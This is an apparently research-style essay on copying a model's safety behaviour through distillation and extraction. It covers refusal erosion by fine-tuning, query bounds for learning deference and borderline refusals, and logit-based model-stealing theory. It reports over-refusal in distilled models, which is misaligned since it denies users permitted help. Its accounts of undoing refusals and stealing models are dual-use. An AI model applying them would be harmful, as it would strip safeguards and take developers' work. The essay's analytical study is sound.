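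Collecting more refusals can do harm. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), adding safety examples to the training data reduced harmful answers without lowering general ability, but adding too many made the models refuse safe requests.

Refused requests alone can't show a clone where the teacher stops refusing, however many there are. Ordinary instructions add little, because most are nothing like the requests the teacher refuses. The clone needs examples of requests that resemble the refused ones but that the teacher answered, and collecting these takes additional queries. Kim and Kim's experiment doesn't show how many, because it compared their models with a common-sense standard instead of with one teacher's decisions.

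The starting model can matter more than the number of examples. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) took chat models that already refused harmful requests and damaged those refusals by further training. After training on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave unsafe replies to 95.5% of harmful requests, up from 1.5%. Further training on a single refusal brought the rate down to zero. In the same test, a Mistral model's rate rose from 23.6% to 98.5%, then fell to 16.4%.

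The researchers used an optimisation method to select that refusal from 256 candidates, so one picked at random might work less well. More importantly, the models had already learned to refuse before the experiment, and the example restored that behaviour. A copier whose starting model has had safety training could see the same effect. One or two recorded refusals might be enough to make the clone refuse, but the boundary between what it refuses and what it answers would then come mostly from the starting model and could differ from the teacher's.

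### Distilling safety from a teacher

In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) trained four chat models to be safer using only 100 harmful requests, which they say is less than 1% of the data earlier methods needed. Each model's teacher was a copy of that model with the refusal direction added to its activity, which made it refuse almost everything. The student wrote eight replies to each harmful request, and training moved its probabilities towards the teacher's for only 50 tokens typical of refusals. They also used 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions to find the direction and choose the tokens.

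The table shows each model's average share of unsafe replies across seven safety tests, and the share of 805 harmless instructions it refused, before and after training.

| Model | Unsafe replies, before and after | Harmless instructions refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87%, 0.91% | 2.24%, 3.98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59%, 1.48% | 1.37%, 2.73% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26%, 4.06% | 2.11%, 2.24% |
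| Llama-3-8B | 3.75%, 3.54% | 1.61%, 1.24% |

The Qwen models became considerably safer, while Llama-3-8B barely changed. Average scores on tests of general ability moved by less than one point for all four models. The teachers refused at least 95% of the harmless instructions, but the students didn't learn to do this, probably because they trained only on harmful requests. The harmless instructions included questions such as who Larry Page is, which are far from the boundary between harmless and harmful requests. Good results on them rule out wholesale over-refusal, but are only weak evidence of how the students handle harmless requests that look harmful.

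The result suggests that a small, narrowly targeted change can make refusals more reliable in a model that can already refuse. Li and colleagues point out that their method works only if the original model has that ability. The result doesn't show how many queries an outside copier would need, because the 100 requests led to 800 replies and the teacher had to supply probabilities for text that the student had written, which ordinary commercial interfaces don't offer.

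*"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the situation of an outside copier. The study compared ordinary training on a teacher's text with the researchers' own method, and included two sets of safety prompts, DiaSafety and SafeRLHF. An automatic scoring service rated the clone's replies for toxicity, insults, profanity, severe toxicity and threats. On SafeRLHF, the toxicity score fell from 7.92 for the starting model to 4.87 after ordinary training and 3.55 with the new method. The profanity score fell from 2.80 to 1.66 after ordinary training but was 2.84 with the new method.

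These scores measure how offensive the wording is, so a polite reply with instructions for making a weapon could score well and a refusal that quotes an insult could score badly. Liang and colleagues give no scores for the teacher on these tests, so the clone's scores don't show how closely it copied the teacher. They used 16 queries for each translation task and 64 for each question-answering task, but they list no number of queries beside the safety scores. The clone started as a version of Llama-3-8B that had already been trained to follow instructions. The experiment shows that training on a teacher's replies can make a clone's language less toxic, but not whether safety took more or fewer queries than translation.

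### A list of unrelated exceptions

A boundary takes few queries to learn because each answer also settles many other cases. If the teacher refuses a request at one point on a scale of danger, it will also refuse any more dangerous request on that scale. Judgments in tail cases may not be ordered this way. For example, knowing that a teacher kept a folder of legal records doesn't show whether it would wake a manager at night about a failing backup.

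Take *k* situations in which the teacher could act in one of two ways, and suppose that no decision gives any information about another. There are 2<sup>*k*</sup> possible teachers, and each answer rules out half of those that remain, so identifying the right one takes *k* answers. A copier who stops after *m* answers has to guess the rest and will get about half of them right. The clone then agrees with the teacher on a share

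$$\frac{m}{k} + \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{m}{k}\right)$$

of the situations on average. To reach 95%, *m* has to be 90% of *k*. For 1,000 situations that is 900 queries, whereas about 10 would locate a single cut-off exactly if the same 1,000 situations formed a scale.

Learning theorists describe this difference with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of rules. It is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a rule for every possible pattern of "yes" and "no". Rules that answer "no" below a cut-off and "yes" above it have a VC dimension of 1, since none of them can give "yes" to a lower point and "no" to a higher one. For *k* unrelated decisions, the VC dimension is *k*.

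A clone usually won't have to guess at random, because its starting model can already judge many situations. Suppose it agrees with the teacher in 90% of the 1,000 situations. The copier doesn't know which 100 are wrong, so it has to check them one by one, as in the search for a rare refusal. After *m* queries in random order, average agreement is 90% plus 10% × *m*/1,000. Reaching 95% takes 500 queries and reaching 99% takes 900. A better starting model raises the clone's initial agreement, but the number of queries needed to correct the remaining errors still grows with the number of situations.

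One reply can contain more than a single "yes" or "no". A prompt could describe 20 situations, which would cut 1,000 queries to 50, although the teacher would still make 1,000 decisions. Its answer about a one-line description may also differ from what it does in the middle of a task. If the teacher explains a decision, the explanation might apply to other situations, but only if they really have something in common with the one explained.

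The main uncertainty about tail-case judgment is whether rare cases share principles. A teacher that keeps legal records because nobody could replace them would probably also keep the last copy of a family's photographs. A clone could learn that principle from a handful of examples, especially if its starting model can already identify what is replaceable. The count of 900 queries applies only to the part of the teacher's judgment that no shared principle explains, and the experiments on refusals don't show how large that part is.

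### Borderline cases where the answer varies

The discussion so far has assumed that the teacher always responds the same way in a given situation. Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, so a teacher may refuse a borderline request on one try and answer it on the next. If it refuses 60% of the time, a clone that always refuses will agree with it on 60% of tries, and no clone can do better. The copier therefore cannot reach 95% conditional fidelity on such requests, however many queries it sends.

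Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, proved a lower bound on the number of queries that this kind of variation can force on a learner. It uses three quantities:

- *d* is the VC dimension of the class of rules the learner considers.
- η is the error rate of the best rule in that class. It is above zero when the teacher's answers vary, because even the best rule will sometimes disagree with them.
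- ε is the additional error that the learner is willing to accept.

The theorem holds for any class with a finite *d* greater than 1, as long as η is at most 1/4 and at least 2ε. For every such class there is a set of inputs and answers on which a learner needs on the order of

$$\frac{d\,\eta^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

queries to have even a 50% chance of an error rate no higher than η + ε. This is true even if the learner chooses which inputs to have labelled.

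The proof uses one common input that always gets the same answer, and *d* − 1 rare inputs that get "yes" either slightly more or slightly less than half the time. Learning the more likely answer for one rare input doesn't help predict it for the others, so they behave like unrelated exceptions, and the learner has to query each one repeatedly.

With *d* = 100, η = 0.10 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 10,000. At these values, the teacher's answers to each of the 99 rare inputs in the proof's construction split about 58 to 42, and the learner has to identify the more common answer for about three-quarters of those inputs. Querying each input 17 times and taking the majority answer would roughly achieve this, using about 1,700 queries in total. If the answers never varied, 99 queries would settle them all. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so it is more useful for comparisons than for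 exact counts. For example, halving ε quadruples the bound.

For a learner that receives inputs at random, the bound is of order *d*η/ε<sup>2</sup>, ten times as large in this example. Such a learner wastes queries on the common input, whose answer is soon obvious. A copier who chooses the inputs avoids that waste but still has to ask repeatedly about the rare ones. So even a copier who can write prompts that trigger a rare behaviour needs repeated queries to learn how the teacher treats its borderline cases.

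Copying how often the teacher refuses takes more queries than copying which way it leans. For a request that the teacher refuses about half the time, the number of repeats needed to estimate the probability to within 0.1 with 95% confidence is

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.1^2} \approx 96.$$

Estimating the teacher's refusal rate on one request to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, takes about 384 repeats if the rate is near one half. If the teacher refuses 90% of the time, about 35 repeats are enough to estimate the rate to within 0.1. For 100 unrelated borderline requests with refusal rates near one half, estimating each rate to within 0.1 takes about 9,600 queries in total.

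A copier needs fewer repeats when requests are related. If the refusal rate rises smoothly as requests become more dangerous, a clone can learn the trend from one answer to each of many different requests. Repeats are also unnecessary if the interface returns probabilities, or if the copier can switch off the random choice of tokens and wants only the teacher's most likely behaviour. The need for repeats isn't specific to safety, since a copier would need just as many to reproduce how often a teacher gets a hard sum wrong.

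### Rules that depend on what came before

Whether a model refuses usually depends on one request, while whether it defers depends on who gave which instruction, what the model has already done and whether anyone has told it to stop. Ten earlier events, each with two possible outcomes, give 1,024 possible histories, and 20 give more than a million.

The number of histories matters only if the teacher's decision depends on all their details. If each of the three authorities in OpenAI's chain of command can demand an action, forbid it or not mention it, there are 27 combinations. A teacher that always follows the highest-ranked authority to have given an instruction can handle all 27 with one ranking. Three tests, one for each pair of authorities, reveal that ranking, and someone who has read the Model Spec can predict the results.

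For several kinds of rule over 1,024 situations, the table gives the number of queries a copier needs to reach 95% agreement with the teacher. These numbers assume that the teacher always answers the same situation the same way, and that the copier knows the kind of rule but has no other way to predict the answers.

| What the teacher's decision depends on | Behaviour it could describe | Queries |
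|---|---|---|
| One cut-off on a scale of danger | Plain refusals on one subject | 4 |
| The latest of ten events | Stopping when told | 2 |
| The latest three of ten events, in no regular pattern | Deference that depends on recent context | 8 |
| All ten events, in no regular pattern | Deference that depends on the whole history | 922 |
| A separate decision for each situation | Tail-case judgment with no shared principle | 922 |

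Deference could therefore be as easy to learn as a plain refusal or as hard as a list of exceptions, and it probably includes behaviours of both kinds. Stopping when told has an obvious trigger and ought to follow a short rule. Accepting correction is harder to learn, because a teacher should presumably give way when a user points out a real mistake but not when the user is wrong, and telling these apart takes knowledge of the subject. Asking before an irreversible step requires the model to recognise that the step is irreversible. Deleting a file may be harmless with a backup and disastrous without one, so this part of deference has the same kind of exceptions as tail-case judgment.

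Each test of deference can also take more work. To see whether a teacher stops after 20 steps of a task, the copier needs a task with at least 20 steps. If the teacher stops only some of the time, estimating that one probability to within 0.1 could take 96 repeats, or 1,920 steps. The copier can shorten this by writing the earlier steps itself and asking the teacher only for the next one, but the teacher might behave differently when it has produced the earlier steps itself.

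Long tasks add another difficulty, because the clone's mistakes change the situations it meets. A clone that matches the teacher's next step 99% of the time has only about a 61% chance of matching it for 50 steps in a row, if the errors are independent. After taking a different step, it may face a situation missing from the teacher's recorded work, such as being told to stop when a folder is half deleted. Li and colleagues addressed a small version of this problem by having the teacher assess replies the student wrote. An outside copier would have to show the teacher the clone's unfinished tasks and ask what to do next, which takes new queries each time the clone goes wrong in a new way.

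The experiments with SafeSteer, LoRD and small safety datasets tested refusals or offensive language, so they don't show how many queries it takes to copy deference. Theory alone predicts that a clone could learn the order of authority and the response to a plain "stop" from a few well-chosen tests, but would need many more where the right response depends on details from early in a task or on detecting that a step is irreversible.

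## Why capabilities can be the harder part to copy

A refusal is often one sentence long, and the same sentence can answer thousands of requests. Programs and answers about medieval coinage vary from request to request, and each shows only a small part of what the teacher knows. A clone might therefore need a few hundred examples to learn to refuse but millions to learn the teacher's skills. This argument is strongest for plain refusals of obviously dangerous requests, and several experiments support it.

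### How little a refusal changes

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared Llama and Gemma chat models with versions that had no safety training. The next-token probabilities of the two versions differed much more over the first few tokens of a reply than later on. Once a reply begins with "I cannot", even a model without safety training will usually decline, because that is how such sentences continue in ordinary text. Training can therefore make a model look safe just by making those opening words more likely.

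*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tested how much of this kind of training a shallow change could reproduce. The researchers adjusted only the linear layer that turns the original model's internal activity into token scores. This eliminated unsafe and toxic replies in their tests, but it recovered only 58% of the improvement on school mathematics problems and 78% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

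These results fit the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) attributes to Zhou and colleagues. Under this hypothesis, models get most of their knowledge and skill from their initial training on text, and later training mainly changes the style of their answers. If that is right, someone with a good starting model can copy the teacher's style of answering with a few queries, but not its knowledge.

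### Copies of ChatGPT in 2023

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT data. Most of the data was a broad collection that people had already posted online, including about 50,000 shared conversations. They also made a targeted set of 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of the Natural Questions test.

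In blind comparisons on 255 prompts, crowd workers rated about 70% of the outputs from clones trained on broad data as equal to ChatGPT's or better. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the starting model also used one 13% of the time, and a clone trained on 150 million tokens did so 81% of the time. A second reply from ChatGPT itself used a list again 83% of the time, so the clone had almost no room to improve on this measure.

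Knowledge was another matter. The table gives scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31.

| Starting model | Before copying | After broad data | After targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Broad data made both models worse, while 6,000 targeted examples closed almost two-thirds of the larger model's gap. Broad data didn't improve coding or general knowledge either, whereas a larger starting model did. But the results show that the choice of questions matters as much for capabilities as for refusals. The researchers didn't try active learning, which they noted might have made copying more efficient.

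The clones' replies also became less toxic as the amount of broad data grew. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the clones had inherited ChatGPT's "safety and toxicity style", including its habit of declining some requests. This is the best evidence in the study that safety is the easier part to copy, since the same data lowered factual scores. However, an automatic service scored only the toxicity of the text, so the results can't show whether a clone declined the same requests as ChatGPT.

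### What reasoning traces changed

Two years later, copying worked much better for mathematics and code. Developers had begun to train clones on reasoning traces, in which the teacher works through a problem step by step before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes clones trained on 800,000 samples produced with the reasoning model of that name. A clone with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, a competition for high-school students, compared with 79.8% for the teacher. The same starting model reached only 47.0% when trained without a teacher, through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

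The advantage of copying a teacher over using reinforcement learning alone varies. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares the two methods by average score across several tests, using models from two companies. DeepSeek's clone scored 71.55, while its model trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 58.45. Mistral's scores were much closer, at 60.71 and 58.91.

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1.2 million answers from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. Its score rose from 8.0 to 53.3 on AIME 2025 and from 16.3 to 51.7 on recent programming problems. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers specialist knowledge in many fields, its score fell from 12.7 to 10.2. Scores that low may mostly reflect guessing, but they are no evidence that the model gained specialist knowledge along with its reasoning.

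Besides the addition of reasoning traces, the starting models had improved since 2023 and the datasets had grown. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* puts the OpenThoughts data at about 10 billion tokens, some 67 times the most that Gudibande and colleagues used. That is more than 8,000 tokens per answer, so a single query gave the clone thousands of the teacher's choices to learn from, while a stock refusal gives it one decision. A reasoning skill may therefore take fewer queries to copy than the length of its answers suggests.

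Guha and colleagues also found that collecting several answers to each question worked about as well as asking more questions. This makes sense if the clone is learning methods that apply to many problems, but would be surprising if it were learning a list of unrelated facts. Reasoning of this kind seems more like a single boundary than a list of exceptions.

More answers from the teacher don't always help a clone, because it can't learn from every correct solution. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although it scored lower on the tests. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found that strong teachers often failed to help students that were much weaker, and that neither size nor model family predicted which teacher-student pairs would work. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) measures how well a correct solution suits a student by showing the student part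 of it and checking how often the student can finish it. Where the fit is poor, the clone's performance may level off well below the teacher's, however many queries the copier sends.

### Skills that need the clone's own practice

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, calls the benefits of copying "very jagged" in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay for the newsletter Interconnects (February 2026). A developer that hasn't yet built its own training for a skill can gain a great deal, quickly, from a leading model's answers. In other cases, training on another model's answers unexpectedly makes the developer's model worse, and working out how to use them is a research problem in itself.

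Lambert estimated that the largest copying campaigns Anthropic had reported involved 150 to 400 billion tokens, while a comparable Olmo 3 dataset had 20 billion. He thought the data from these campaigns could meaningfully improve a model, but he didn't think it was crucial to the abilities of the companies doing the copying.

Lambert's main reason is that the best models now depend on reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The attempts have to come from the model being trained, because the training corrects what that model tends to do. Generating them takes most of the computation, and Lambert points out that another model's text can't replace them.

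In a follow-up, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives to open models*, Lambert describes copied answers as a way to start a model off in a new field, with "A TON of work" still to do afterwards. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at Zyphra, which itself trains on other models' answers, makes the same point. It adds that DeepSeek had already trained one reasoning model without starting from copied answers, though less efficiently.

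*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) reports how much a student model gained from practice. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on a teacher's records of multi-step problem solving averaged 41.8 on mathematics tests. It averaged 49.3 when its training had it make its own attempts, used the teacher's corrections and added a short period of reinforcement learning.

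tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) give copying more weight. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, they think it has a "plausibly significant influence" on what Chinese models can do. Lambert expects the effect to be hard to measure, so the disagreement is largely a matter of judgment.

Even if Lambert is right, his argument is about the total resources needed to copy a skill, not the number of queries. A clone can practise on mathematics problems without querying the teacher, because the answers can be checked independently. Copying a skill this way can therefore take a lot of computing but few queries. No program can check whether this particular teacher would have kept a doubtful file, so a copier who wants to reproduce that judgment has to query the teacher. In this respect, judgment in rare cases is harder to copy than mathematics.

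### Capabilities have rare parts too

A teacher's knowledge includes many facts that hardly anyone asks about. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) found that a model's accuracy on a factual question depends on how many relevant documents it saw in training. They estimated that the models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on facts that few training documents covered.

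A model can reason well and still know few obscure facts. In DeepSeek's tests, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 63.6 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but only 7.0 on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. GPT-4o scored 9.3 on AIME and 38.2 on SimpleQA. DeepSeek published its clones' scores in mathematics, science and code but not on SimpleQA, and those scores don't show how many of the teacher's obscure facts the clones learned.

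Unusual skills have the same problem. *CoLoTa* (2025) cites work by Zhou and colleagues in which models with advanced coding skills did considerably worse on tasks with infrequent labels than with frequent ones. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) adds that the usual evaluations hide rare knowledge failures, much as overall fidelity hides a missing refusal.

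A copier sending ordinary queries needs as many to encounter a rare skill as to encounter an equally rare refusal. Obscure facts may take many more queries to copy, because one fact seldom reveals another. Suppose the teacher model can state a million such facts and the copier's starting model can state 300,000 of them. If the copier can't tell which facts are missing and asks about one at a time in random order, it needs about 930,000 queries before the clone can state 95% of them. This assumes that the clone learns every fact from a single example. The copier could avoid many of these queries by looking the facts up elsewhere.

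A fair comparison therefore has to match how often two behaviours appear and how much one example reveals about the next.

| How often it appears | Does one example help with others? | Capability | Safety behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often | Yes | Everyday grammar | Cautious tone about medicines |
| Rarely | Yes | Translating a language with few speakers | Refusing to help make a bomb |
| Rarely | No | Obscure facts | Tail-case judgments with no shared principle |

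Gudibande and colleagues' results on toxicity and factual recall belong in different rows, because a polite tone is widespread and each fact is rare. Mansurov and colleagues' comparison of benchmark knowledge with a planted refusal has the opposite bias, because the refusal was the rare behaviour. In the last row, capabilities could well take more queries in total to copy, because a teacher's obscure facts probably far outnumber its unrelated safety judgments.

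### Copying the words without the judgment

The evidence that safety is easy to copy comes mostly from tests with toxic or plainly harmful prompts, which a clone can pass by learning what a refusal sounds like. Gudibande and colleagues found a similar problem with capabilities. When asked to compare two learning algorithms, their best clone gave a well-organised answer in ChatGPT's style that was completely wrong. It hadn't copied ChatGPT's knowledge of algorithms, just as a clone that says "I cannot help with that" at the wrong times hasn't copied ChatGPT's judgment about when to refuse.

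A model can learn to refuse without learning when refusal is appropriate. *ThinkSafe* (2026) tested a method that trains a model on refusals with a fixed piece of reasoning attached. A small Qwen model trained this way refused 83.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a set designed to catch excessive refusal. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models distilled from a reasoning teacher refused 32% of harmless moral questions, against 0.52% for an ordinary instruction-trained model. But they refused only 8.15% of questions about events after their training data ended, where declining would often have been wise. A general increase in caution can't explain why they refused too often in one area and too rarely in the other.

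These figures show that a model can reproduce refusals without reliably recognising when to refuse. They don't measure how faithfully the clones copied their teacher, because a teacher with the same faults would have produced the same clones. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) found that training on a teacher's refusals can leave a student less safe. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) warns that current defences may mainly push models towards refusing, without making them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

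*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) looked at where in its reasoning a model settles on refusing. In an 8-billion-parameter clone of DeepSeek-R1, whether the model refused depended on the opening sentence, while in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B the refusal developed gradually. The paper suggests that imitation may produce "the form of deliberation without its full function". The two models differ in many other ways, so this explanation is possible but not demonstrated.

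Automated scoring can hide the difference. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, models that judge safety tend to rely on signs such as whether a reply contains a refusal. A clone that has learned only the wording will score well with such a judge. The SafeSteer students refused selectively, but they can't have learned that from teachers that refused nearly everything.

### An experiment that could settle it

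The design of *Imprinting* (2026) deals with part of the problem. The researchers made versions of a teacher that differed in how willing they were to comply with harmful requests. They gave every version the same science and mathematics questions, kept only the questions that all of them could answer correctly, and trained one student on each version's answers. Because the questions and the correctness of the answers were the same for every student, differences between the students can be traced to the teachers.

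A test of query complexity could apply the same idea to one safety rule and one skill. The researchers would add both to a teacher and keep a copy of the teacher without them. Clones of that copy would show what the starting model contributes by itself. The rule and the skill would each come up in, say, one ordinary query in 1,000, and before any copying, the starting model would agree with the teacher equally often on both.

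Matching the complexity of the safety behaviour and the skill is harder, since a refusal and a mathematical proof have no common scale. One solution is to make both yes-or-no decisions that depend on the same number of features. For example, the safety behaviour could be deciding whether to refuse a request, and the skill could be judging whether a sentence is grammatical in an invented language. Replies would have the same length and amount of explanation, so each query would reveal about as much in either case. The copier would also start with equally good descriptions of both subjects.

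The test sets would need as many near misses as real cases. The score would be how often the clone's answers match the teacher's, relative to how often the teacher's own answers match when a query is repeated. The researchers would then plot fidelity against the number of queries for each behaviour, separately for ordinary and chosen queries, and compare the curves. If the curves for the two behaviours matched, safety behaviours would be hard to copy because they are rare and complex, as some capabilities are too. If the safety rule still took more queries, something particular to safety would have to be the cause, such as earlier safety training in the starting model that pulls the clone towards a different boundary.

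## What output probabilities reveal about behaviour no query triggered

A copier who sends only harmless questions never sees the teacher refuse a dangerous one, so a clone trained only on the teacher's text has no refusals to learn from. If the teacher also returns its output probabilities, these may contain a little information about its refusals, because safety training can make the opening words of a refusal slightly more likely even on harmless questions. If a clone could learn from these small differences, the copier would need to search much less for inputs that trigger refusals.

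### What probabilities add to a reply

Suppose safety training raised the probability that a reply to some harmless question opens with "Sorry" from 0.1% to 0.2%. A copier who sees only text would have to ask the question roughly 7,700 times to estimate the new probability to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence. The copier could read that probability from a single query if the model returned its full list of next-token probabilities.

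Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, quantified this advantage for whole texts. The total variation distance between two models is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of texts. Each query in the paper supplies the beginning of a text and returns either one sampled token or the full list of probabilities for the next token. For texts of *n* tokens, with at most *K* possible tokens at each position, estimating the distance to within ε takes about *n*<sup>2</sup>*K*/ε<sup>2</sup> queries with samples and *n*/ε<sup>2</sup> with lists. With *n* = 100, *K* = 20 and ε = 0.1, that is 20 million queries with samples and 10,000 with lists, ignoring constants and logarithms.

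Only part of this gap is known to be unavoidable. Price and colleagues prove that working from samples takes at least about *K*/log *K* times as many queries as working from lists, which is roughly 7 times as many here. A better method might remove some of the rest of the gap. Measuring a difference is also easier than copying a model.

The probabilities that a server returns can vary slightly between identical calls. When Price and colleagues repeatedly sent the same text to five Qwen models, some of the variation arose because the server was processing other requests at the same time. Averaging over repeated calls reduced this variation enough to distinguish real differences between models from noise. A copier looking for a shift of a tenth of a percentage point may therefore have to repeat some queries.

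Output probabilities reveal a behaviour only if it changes the probabilities that the copier sees. Rege (2026), in *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training*, considers two models whose next-token probabilities are identical except after certain reply openings. If a reply to a given prompt has probability *r* of starting with one of them, a copier who sends the prompt *q* times has at most a *q* × *r* chance of seeing any difference between the models. This holds even if each query returns the full list of probabilities at every position. With *r* = 1 in 10,000 and 100 queries, the chance is at most 1%.

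A copier who can write the beginning of the teacher's reply avoids this limit. In one of Rege's examples, the teacher slightly favours one hidden sequence of tokens, and any wrong token leads to replies that carry no information. If the teacher picks the right token half the time, a copier who can only request complete replies needs at least 175,000 of them to learn how a 20-token sequence ends. A copier who can return to a partial reply and ask for the next token can recover the whole sequence with about 2,100 queries, assuming a vocabulary of about 1,000 tokens and a 95% chance of success. Choosing how a reply begins would also help a copier learn deference, which may depend on what the teacher did many steps earlier.

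Rege's theorem concerns a single prompt, but the reasoning extends to many. If a password changed a teacher's behaviour but left its probabilities on every other prompt unchanged, a copier who never sent the password could learn nothing about its effect. Training probably doesn't isolate behaviours this completely, because it adjusts parameters that the model uses for every prompt. How much training on the password changes the probabilities on other prompts depends on how the teacher's answers to different prompts are related.

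### Building one answer from others

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found that these answers are closely related. They arrange a model's logits in a large table, or matrix. Each row stands for a prompt *h*, and each column for a continuation *f* followed by one candidate next token *z*. The entry is

$$L(z \mid h, f) = \log P(z \mid h f) - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{z' \in V} \log P(z' \mid h f),$$

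where *hf* is the prompt followed by the continuation and *V* is the vocabulary. The subtraction centres the logits on zero. A complete row contains everything needed to generate any continuation of its prompt.

A matrix has rank *d* if every row is a weighted sum of the same *d* rows, and no smaller set of rows would be enough. Suppose the row for prompt C equals 0.7 times the row for prompt A plus 0.3 times the row for prompt B. Anyone who knows those weights can use the model's probabilities after A and B to work out how it would continue C. A model has low logit rank if a small number of rows is enough to build the rows for all possible prompts. If a real teacher had this property exactly, its answers to harmless prompts could reveal its answers to dangerous ones, much as Dasgupta's second circle revealed a rare region on the first.

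Real models have the property only approximately. Golowich and colleagues tested five open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on text that included encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and code. For their largest matrices, they combined about 10,000 prompts with about 10,000 continuations and kept the 50 most likely next tokens for each continuation. They broke each matrix into separate patterns and ranked them by strength. For OLMo-7b, the strength of the *i*-th pattern fell roughly in proportion to *i*<sup>−0.536</sup>.

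If this exponent is above 0.5, a fixed number of patterns approximates the matrix to a given accuracy, however large the matrix grows. Below 0.5, high accuracy requires a number of patterns proportional to the size of the matrix. An untrained version of OLMo-1b had an exponent of about 0.374, so the structure comes from training. But the trained model's exponent of 0.536 is only just above the threshold, so accuracy improves slowly as patterns are added.

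Golowich and colleagues then used these relationships to generate text. They took 50 passages from Wikipedia as target prompts and expressed each one's row as a weighted sum of the rows for other prompts. To continue a target, they queried OLMo-1b only on the other prompts, combined the resulting logits using those weights and sampled the next token. They tried this with other Wikipedia passages and with nonsense made by shuffling the tokens of such passages. In both cases, the resulting probabilities over 15 tokens were closer to OLMo-1b's own than those of a version from earlier in its training.

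The experiment doesn't show that a copier can reconstruct the answer to a prompt it has never sent, because the researchers had to query the model on the target prompt, followed by many continuations, to find the weights. They suggest that another model could supply the weights instead, since the relationships between prompts were similar across models, but they left this to later work. The targets were also encyclopedia passages, and the results were averages. A weighted sum of ordinary answers might miss a sudden switch from answering to refusing.

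### Learning a whole model from such queries

Theorists have proved that a learner can copy an entire model if the model's answers are related closely enough. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) gave an early proof, using a matrix of the probabilities of whole continuations instead of logits. The learner supplies the beginning of a sequence and receives only the text of a randomly sampled continuation. If the matrix has low rank, the learner can produce a copy within total variation distance η of the teacher, using a number of queries polynomial in the rank, the vocabulary size, the length of the text and 1/η. The result covers every hidden Markov model, an early kind of language model that moves between a fixed set of hidden states.

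Modern language models don't meet this condition. Golowich, Liu and Shetty point out in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) that two different prompts usually share almost no likely continuations. A row of probabilities is therefore hardly ever a mixture of other rows. Logits also record how unlikely each continuation is, so their rows can still be related.

The December 2025 paper proves that a learner who can request the full list of logits after any text can copy a model with approximately low logit rank in polynomial time. The learner keeps a set of representative prompts and a set of test continuations, and uses them to build a draft copy. It samples new text from the original model and compares that model's logits with the draft's. Where they disagree, it adds the continuation that exposed the error to its test set and starts again. If the rank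 is *d*, this happens at most about *d* times per position in the text, ignoring logarithmic factors, because each error reveals a direction that the earlier tests didn't cover.

Full logits matter here because random samples alone are not enough. Even models of logit rank 2 can encode a problem called noisy parity, and researchers widely believe that no efficient method can solve it from random samples. Golowich and colleagues also ran a simplified version of their method on a small model trained on children's stories. The copy, which had a rank of 4,000, produced readable but odd sentences.

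Two features of the theorem limit how far it applies to large commercial models. First, a polynomial number of queries can still be enormous. Multiplying a rank of 500 by a vocabulary of 100,000 and a length of 100 gives 5 billion, and the theorem allows higher powers of these quantities. Second, the theorem requires the approximation error to fall as a high power of the rank. For OLMo2-1b, Golowich and colleagues measured a fall of about 1/*d*<sup>0.1</sup>, where *d* is the rank. At that rate, halving the error takes 1,024 times the rank.

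### A guarantee that can miss every refusal

The theorems bound total variation distance, which, like overall fidelity, can fail to reveal a missing refusal. If the teacher refuses in one text out of 10,000, a clone that never refuses but otherwise matches it is at a distance of only 0.0001. A bound of 0.01 would still hold for this clone, and for one that missed a behaviour a hundred times as common.

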